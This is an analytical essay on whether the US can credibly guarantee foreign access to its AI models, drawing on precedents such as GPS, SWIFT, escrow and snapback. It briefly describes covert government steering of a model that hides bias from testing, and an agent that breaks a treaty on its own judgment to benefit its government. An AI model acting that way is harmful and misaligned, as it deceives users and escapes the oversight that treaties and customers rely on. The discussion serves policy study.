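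None of these tools offers much protection against covert steering. A government could order a supplier to make its next model favour certain interests and to keep quiet about it. It is unclear whether American law allows such an order, and there is no public evidence of one. The altered model would reach the trustee, the escrow agent and the hospital's own servers looking like an ordinary update. The hospital could keep the old version and test the new one, though such tests often miss hidden bias.

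A supplier also can't promise to put all its future models beyond its government's reach, because the government could ban the export of the next one. Only the government could promise not to do that, and some allies have begun asking Washington for guaranteed access.

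## Can a leading state bind itself?

A hospital can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but Brazil has no court where it can sue the United States for breaking a promise of AI access. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only if they accept its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. The United States lost that case the next year and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the ruling.

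Strong states have still made some promises believable, usually by giving somebody else a hold over them.

### A crown, a victor and a network

Seventeenth-century English kings borrowed heavily and often failed to repay. In 1672 Charles II stopped payments on much of the crown's debt. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that lenders began to trust the crown when it lost the power to cheat them. After the revolution of 1688, the crown could not raise taxes or set aside laws without Parliament, which could also check how it spent its money. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1739.

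Parliament's control was believable partly because it had just removed a king. Its members also came from the classes whose property the crown had taken, so they had their own reasons to prevent further seizures. But lenders took time to be convinced. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that the British government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688.

Congress could restrain an American president in a similar way, but Brazilian patients have no representatives there. They would have to rely on American exporters to argue for them.

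Ikenberry (2001), in *After Victory*, studies countries that have just won a major war. In 1945 the United States could have dominated its allies or withdrawn. Instead it joined institutions such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund, which gave weaker countries a say in how it used its power. In return, it got an international order that others accepted without force and that might outlast its lead. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at binding themselves this way because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

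These institutions made promises harder, but not impossible, to break. The United States had promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price. In 1971, when the promise became too expensive to keep, President Nixon ended it without consulting the allies, who stayed in the rest of the system because they had no better alternative.

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains why restraint is especially hard for a state that controls a network. Payment systems and the internet grow around a few hubs because new users want to connect where everyone else already is. A government with legal power over a hub can spy on what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) or cut others off from it (the *chokepoint effect*). Both powers become more useful as more people depend on the hub, and those people can't easily leave. Farrell and Newman expect that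 a government that uses these powers too often will push others to build their own networks.

### GPS: a power removed from the satellites

The American military, which runs GPS, began degrading the civilian signal in 1990 so that an enemy's receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. American forces used a precise encrypted signal. In 1996 President Clinton promised that the military would stop degrading the civilian signal within ten years, and on 1 May 2000 he ordered it to stop. Civilian receivers became up to ten times more accurate.

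In 2000, the United States turned off Selective Availability, the GPS feature that deliberately degraded civilian signals. For the next seven years, only policy prevented a later president from turning it back on. In September 2007, the Pentagon announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. This removes the option only gradually, because the first GPS III satellite launched in December 2018 and the older ones keep the feature until they retire.

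The United States kept a narrower power when Clinton ended the blurring of the civilian GPS signal. He said the military had shown that it could deny GPS signals to a chosen region. A 1997 law requires the Defense Department to provide the civilian signal worldwide, continuously and free of charge for peaceful uses, but also to find ways to stop enemies from using it.

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though President Clinton had ordered an end to the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals in 2000. European transport ministers approved development in March 2002, despite a letter of objection from Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary. Distrust was only part of the reason, since the European Commission wanted business for European industry as well as independence from a foreign military's satellites. Galileo began serving the public in December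 2016, after Europe had spent billions of euros. Even then it was not fully independent, because Europe had agreed in 2004 to move a planned signal so that American forces could jam it without jamming their own.

Galileo made the American promise easier to believe. Many phones now receive both systems, so the United States would gain little by blurring GPS.

The promise not to blur GPS also had support at home, because GPS sends everybody the same signal and blurring it would have hurt American airlines, farmers and phone makers as well as foreigners. In June 2026, Americans lost access to Fable 5 along with foreigners because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and Congress would hear fewer complaints.

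### SWIFT: a promise with a foreign overseer

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries the messages that banks send one another about international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly ordered it to hand over data so that investigators could trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept a copy of its traffic at a data centre in the United States, so the Treasury could obtain records of a payment between two European banks.

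The New York Times exposed the programme in June 2006. Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law, and in 2007 the Treasury promised to use the data only against terrorism. SWIFT meanwhile built a data centre in Switzerland, and from the start of 2010 it kept messages between European banks out of the United States. The Treasury could no longer get these messages by sending an order to the American data centre, so it needed Europe's agreement.

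The European Parliament used this advantage to get stricter terms. It rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one in July. Under the new terms, Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that each request from the US Treasury is narrow enough. The Treasury can search the data only for people it has reason to connect with terrorism. An overseer appointed by the European Commission works inside the Treasury and can block a search.

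Moving the data had closed off the Treasury's easiest route to it. The Treasury's use of the data it received still depended on its promise, but a European could now check whether it kept that promise. The checks were imperfect. Europol's data-protection inspectors reported in 2011 that the American requests were too vague to assess and that Europol had approved them anyway. In 2013, after press reports that the NSA was getting SWIFT data by other means, the European Parliament called for suspending the agreement. The Commission said it had found no breach and kept the agreement in place.

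The agreement did not cover disconnecting banks. In November 2018 SWIFT disconnected several Iranian banks after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, although the EU wanted trade to continue. Britain, France and Germany created a separate payment channel, INSTEX, but few companies would risk American sanctions to use it. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

A hospital could ask for a similar arrangement, with its notes stored in Brazil and a Brazilian overseer who can see and block searches by the supplier's government. Like the SWIFT agreement, this would do little to stop a shutdown.

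### Allies ask for a guarantee

The June 2026 shutoff came days before a summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in the French town of Évian. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates raised the idea, mainly with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, of exempting "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners. These partners could be countries or companies. The leaders' closing statement promised closer cooperation on AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), but the G7 has no formal power to enforce that promise.

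The EU also asked for access directly. On 23 June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that France dropped its objections after the EU received informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls, for instance on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His first request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he didn't get one, even informally.

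| Date in 2026 | Event | What it gave partners |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 summit | Discussion of a scheme for trusted partners |
| 23 June | The EU joins Pax Silica | No guarantee of access |
| 30 June | The US withdraws its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access that the Commerce Department can withdraw again |
| 15 November | Ten countries, including the US, sign the San Francisco Declaration | A shared duty to protect AI technology |
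| 19 November | A new chip rule takes effect | Licence requirements for five more countries |

The Pax Silica declaration that the EU signed in June isn't legally binding, according to the European Commission, as cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Tao (2026), *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). The San Francisco Declaration, which extends Pax Silica to wider economic security, commits its signatories to better protect sensitive AI technology from theft or illegal acquisition by adversaries (박 (2026), *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*). This mainly protects the countries that own the technology. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate.

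Other governments want several suppliers. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the shutoff showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a manager at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments work with American technology where they can and build around it where they can't.

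The State Department argues against countries building their own AI systems. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg, the under secretary who designed Pax Silica, says that if forty governments each pay for their own cloud and model, they will get forty weak copies of last year's technology. He thinks countries should use the best technology from trusted partners and build something new on top. When the world moved to 5G, the United States had no large domestic maker of core network equipment, so it bought from allies and concentrated on software.

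Helberg is right about the waste. Most countries can't afford a frontier model, and a weak one would serve a hospital badly. But his 5G example omits that when the US government restricted Huawei because it feared the Chinese government's influence, American phone companies could still buy from competing Finnish, Swedish and South Korean suppliers that it trusted. A Brazilian hospital that wants the best hosted model must choose among companies that all answer to the US government. Reiners also objects that Helberg doesn't address why Europeans want independence in the first place.

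### The November chip rule

On 15 November, the day the first ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, released a rule meant mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips abroad that they aren't allowed to buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than that of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already above this limit have 90 days to get a licence.

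The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips might be diverted. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. If the Brazilian hospital network wants new servers to run an open-weight model itself, its vendor now needs a licence to supply advanced chips, unless an exception applies. An American cloud company can bring the same chips into Brazil without a licence and rent them to the hospital. The rule therefore makes it harder for the hospital to run the model on its own servers, the arrangement that gives American suppliers the least access to its data.

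Washington has a legitimate reason for the rule. Chinese companies use data centres in Malaysia and Thailand to train models on advanced chips (The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026)), and a ban on sales to China has little effect if they can rent the same chips in nearby countries. Nothing suggests that the rule aims to give American suppliers more power over hospitals.

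Recent changes in American policy show how little a partner can rely on current policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the system, and formally cancelled most of it in the November rule. Singapore took part in the first Pax Silica summit in December 2025 and was on the new list within a year. Its government replied that Singapore is a "trusted international business hub" and began talks with American officials (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

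A promise from one department may not bind the others, either. G7 delegates had talked mainly to Lutnick about trusted partners, but BIS, which is part of his own department, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS 2026).

### Are the shutoff fears overblown?

Reiners thinks so. He describes the June order as a hasty reaction, and says the administration could coerce its allies without stopping its most profitable companies from selling. Washington also worries about losing customers. In 2025 it relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China, partly to keep the Chinese chipmaker Huawei from taking the market.

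Kilcoyne (2026) argues in *The Sane Insanity of Digital Sovereignty* that countries that depend on each other are safer than those that try to stand alone, and that Europe can't reproduce American clouds and frontier models through industrial policy. A proposed EU law would steer sensitive government work away from suppliers tied to countries outside the EU. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* warns that the law could keep the best AI out of the services that need it most.

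One reply is that a shutdown harms a hospital's patients whether or not anyone meant to coerce Brazil. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, points out that the shutoff worked against the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad. Since the administration could damage its own plan in one evening, it may do so again.

Coercion can also cost a state's companies little if it targets only a few people. CER's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* cites the American sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court as an example of political decisions that can cut off access to technology. Disconnecting a few judges costs American companies almost nothing in sales, so the fear of losing customers does little to prevent it.

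Mutual dependence protects countries that have something the United States needs. The EU has ASML, and the one assurance it received in June concerned export controls on products like ASML's. Brazil has less to bargain with in AI.

Both sides can be right, because the risk a customer can accept depends on how much a shutdown would harm it. Suppose the service is still worth 10 a year more to the hospitals than the next-best option. If a shutdown would leave them only 30 worse off than that option, because doctors can return to their old methods, they should buy the service unless the annual chance of a shutdown is above 25%. One shutdown of 18 days, with older models still running, is no reason to leave. An air-traffic authority that would lose 990 in the same situation should accept a chance of at most 1%, so even an order with no hostile intent is enough to frighten it.

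Reiners reaches a similar practical conclusion. He thinks the fears are exaggerated, but he wants Washington to guarantee access because they are pushing Europeans towards alternatives, including cheap Chinese open-weight models.

### Guarantees in law

A guarantee from the president would last only as long as the president wanted it to. Congress could pass a stronger one, such as a law forbidding the Commerce Department to cut off an approved foreign customer without 90 days' notice, or one requiring a court to approve emergency orders.

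One precedent is a 1988 law in which Congress took away the president's power to use emergency sanctions against the trade in books, films and other "informational materials". In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use those sanctions to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and two federal judges relied mainly on this exemption to stop it. But the exemption did not bind a later Congress. In 2024 Congress passed a law that banned the app unless its owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law.

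Even a law that Congress could later repeal would be a large improvement for a hospital, because Congress acts slowly and in public, so customers would usually have months to prepare instead of an evening. US law has required free worldwide GPS service since 1997, although the military's other duties leave it room to deny the signal in a war. A law on AI would need an emergency exception too, and presidents might stretch it. Lawmakers could limit the damage by making an emergency order expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it.

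### More eyes on secret decisions

A notice period does not protect against secret orders. Patell and Guest, who assumed in their model of overwhelming power that rivals feared for their survival, also suggest changes to American institutions. No single change would be enough, but they think several together might reassure a rival. Their proposals concern weapons and war, so they would need some adapting to protect a customer.

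| Tool | Patell and Guest's proposal for rival states | A version for foreign customers |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Regular talks, which also show whether rivals feel reassured | Warning of planned restrictions |
| Appointments | Leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty | The same, for the officials who issue export orders |
| Secret weapons programmes | No more reports limited to a few members of Congress | Full reports to Congress on secret orders to AI companies |
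| War powers | A duty to consult Congress before a first strike | A duty to consult it before a shutdown affecting allies |
| AI rulebooks | Respect for sovereignty written into the document that says how a model should behave | A ban on helping any government act secretly against a user |

Appointments are the weakest of these, because officials leave and power may change them. Most of what states say in talks doesn't bind them, though talks can reveal a change of attitude early.

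Patell and Guest's ideas about *covert action* matter most to a customer that fears steering. American law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. A secret order to tilt a model's advice in Brazil could fit that definition. The president normally has to tell Congress's intelligence committees before a covert action starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or tell the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline and ending the rule that lets the president keep the full committees uninformed beyond 180 days.

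These changes would put more people in a position to object or leak, which would raise the chance of exposure. But members of Congress might approve of an operation that helped American companies, and the hospital would never hear of it. The SWIFT agreement, by contrast, put a European overseer inside the Treasury because Europeans were at risk.

### Assets held abroad

Patell and Guest also consider having the United States put something valuable in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke its promise. The state would be posting a bond, which raises three difficulties.

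The first problem with escrow is deciding when to return the assets. If the United States got them back after ten years, it could wait ten years and then break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest an asset that can stay in escrow indefinitely because its owner can still use it. The United States could operate many of its AI chips over the internet while housing them in a country it doesn't control. If it broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy them.

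Setting the size of the deposit is also hard. A small deposit would not deter the United States, and Congress would never approve a huge one. The right amount also grows as AI makes the United States richer, while chips lose value quickly. If chips worth $1 billion lost a third of their value each year, they would be worth about $300 million after three years, when the host country might depend on American AI far more. Patell and Guest mention increasing the deposit over time, or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as historical artefacts.

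The third difficulty is that a powerful state might take its assets back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it saw the promise broken, so the United States would have to seize them at the same time as it broke the promise. If the assets were chips, it might not need soldiers. If American law required exported chips to have a remote off-switch, the United States could make them worthless to the host before the host could seize them.

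A promise to customers raises a further problem, because American companies own most of the chips they place abroad. If Brazil seized a company's data centre because Washington had ordered a shutdown, the company would bear the loss. That loss would deter US officials only as far as they cared about the company, so any deposit backing the promise should belong to the US government.

Even a very large deposit can fail to deter a state. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves in countries that promptly froze them. Russia had not set the money aside as a bond, and it may not have expected to lose access to it. An announced bond with clear terms might deter more, but a government that wants something badly enough may accept losing even that much.

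### Penalties that apply automatically

A threat to punish is weak if the injured country might lose its nerve. An automatic penalty reduces this problem because it doesn't need a fresh decision. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent. If a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Russia or China could normally veto sanctions on Iran, but under this "snapback" provision, vetoing the resolution would let the sanctions return.

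Strong states rarely agree to automatic penalties against themselves. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was written to restrain Iran, so the United States faced no automatic penalty when it left in 2018. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the deal's snapback, which restores UN sanctions on Iran, but most of the Security Council refused to recognise its right to do so. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China called the move invalid.

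Customers' governments could write their own penalties. Since December 2023, an EU law has let the bloc restrict a coercive country's trade, public contracts and intellectual property rights, but its governments must vote before using it. They could decide in advance that any shutdown without notice would suspend some of these rights, or allow local operators to use a copy of the supplier's code stored in Europe. The second penalty would both punish the United States and allow the hospital's service to resume.

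The trigger for an automatic penalty has to be hard to fake. A supplier's servers can fail by accident, and a rival company might stage an outage to get the supplier punished. Patell and Guest suggest that a panel might need the power to stop a mistaken penalty, but the stronger state could put pressure on anyone who holds that power. A shutdown is at least easy to see, whereas covert steering would not trigger an automatic penalty because nobody would detect it.

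### AI that obeys treaties

A different approach is to build the promise into the AI. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions except those that would break a particular treaty. Governments would agree on the text of this *AI-guiding treaty*, and each would train its agents to refuse orders that violated it. An agent used by an intelligence agency might, for example, refuse to search a foreign hospital's records for a politician's diagnosis.

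Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that treaties will need this more as AI agents replace human officials. A person who receives an illegal order may refuse, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution. An agent that is loyal but ignores the law has no such reason to hesitate. It might break a treaty without an order because it judged that its government would benefit, and other countries couldn't tell whether it had been ordered to. They cite experiments in which people who delegated tasks to AI cheated more, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than humans did.

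Treaty-following agents might also reduce the need for intrusive inspections. They could make it harder for the leading country to abandon its promises to share the benefits of AI once it no longer needs its partners.

Treaty-following AI agents would protect a hospital only partly. Maas and Olasunkanmi focus on agents that governments use and leave companies' agents for later work. An official can also order a shutdown without any AI, as Lutnick did with a letter. Treaty-following agents could help most against large-scale spying and covert steering, which would take many people to carry out without AI.

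Foreign governments would still have to check that the agents follow the treaty and that no other agents exist. Current training methods can't make a model refuse reliably, and Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training. Each new model would also need the same training as the last. A system that forced every future model to follow the rules might solve that problem, but it would make a badly written rule very hard to correct.

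The United States would also have to want agents that refuse its orders. In 2026 the Pentagon classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the appeals court that upheld the decision pointed to Claude's refusals of government requests. An administration that sees such refusals as a defect is unlikely to sign a treaty that requires them.
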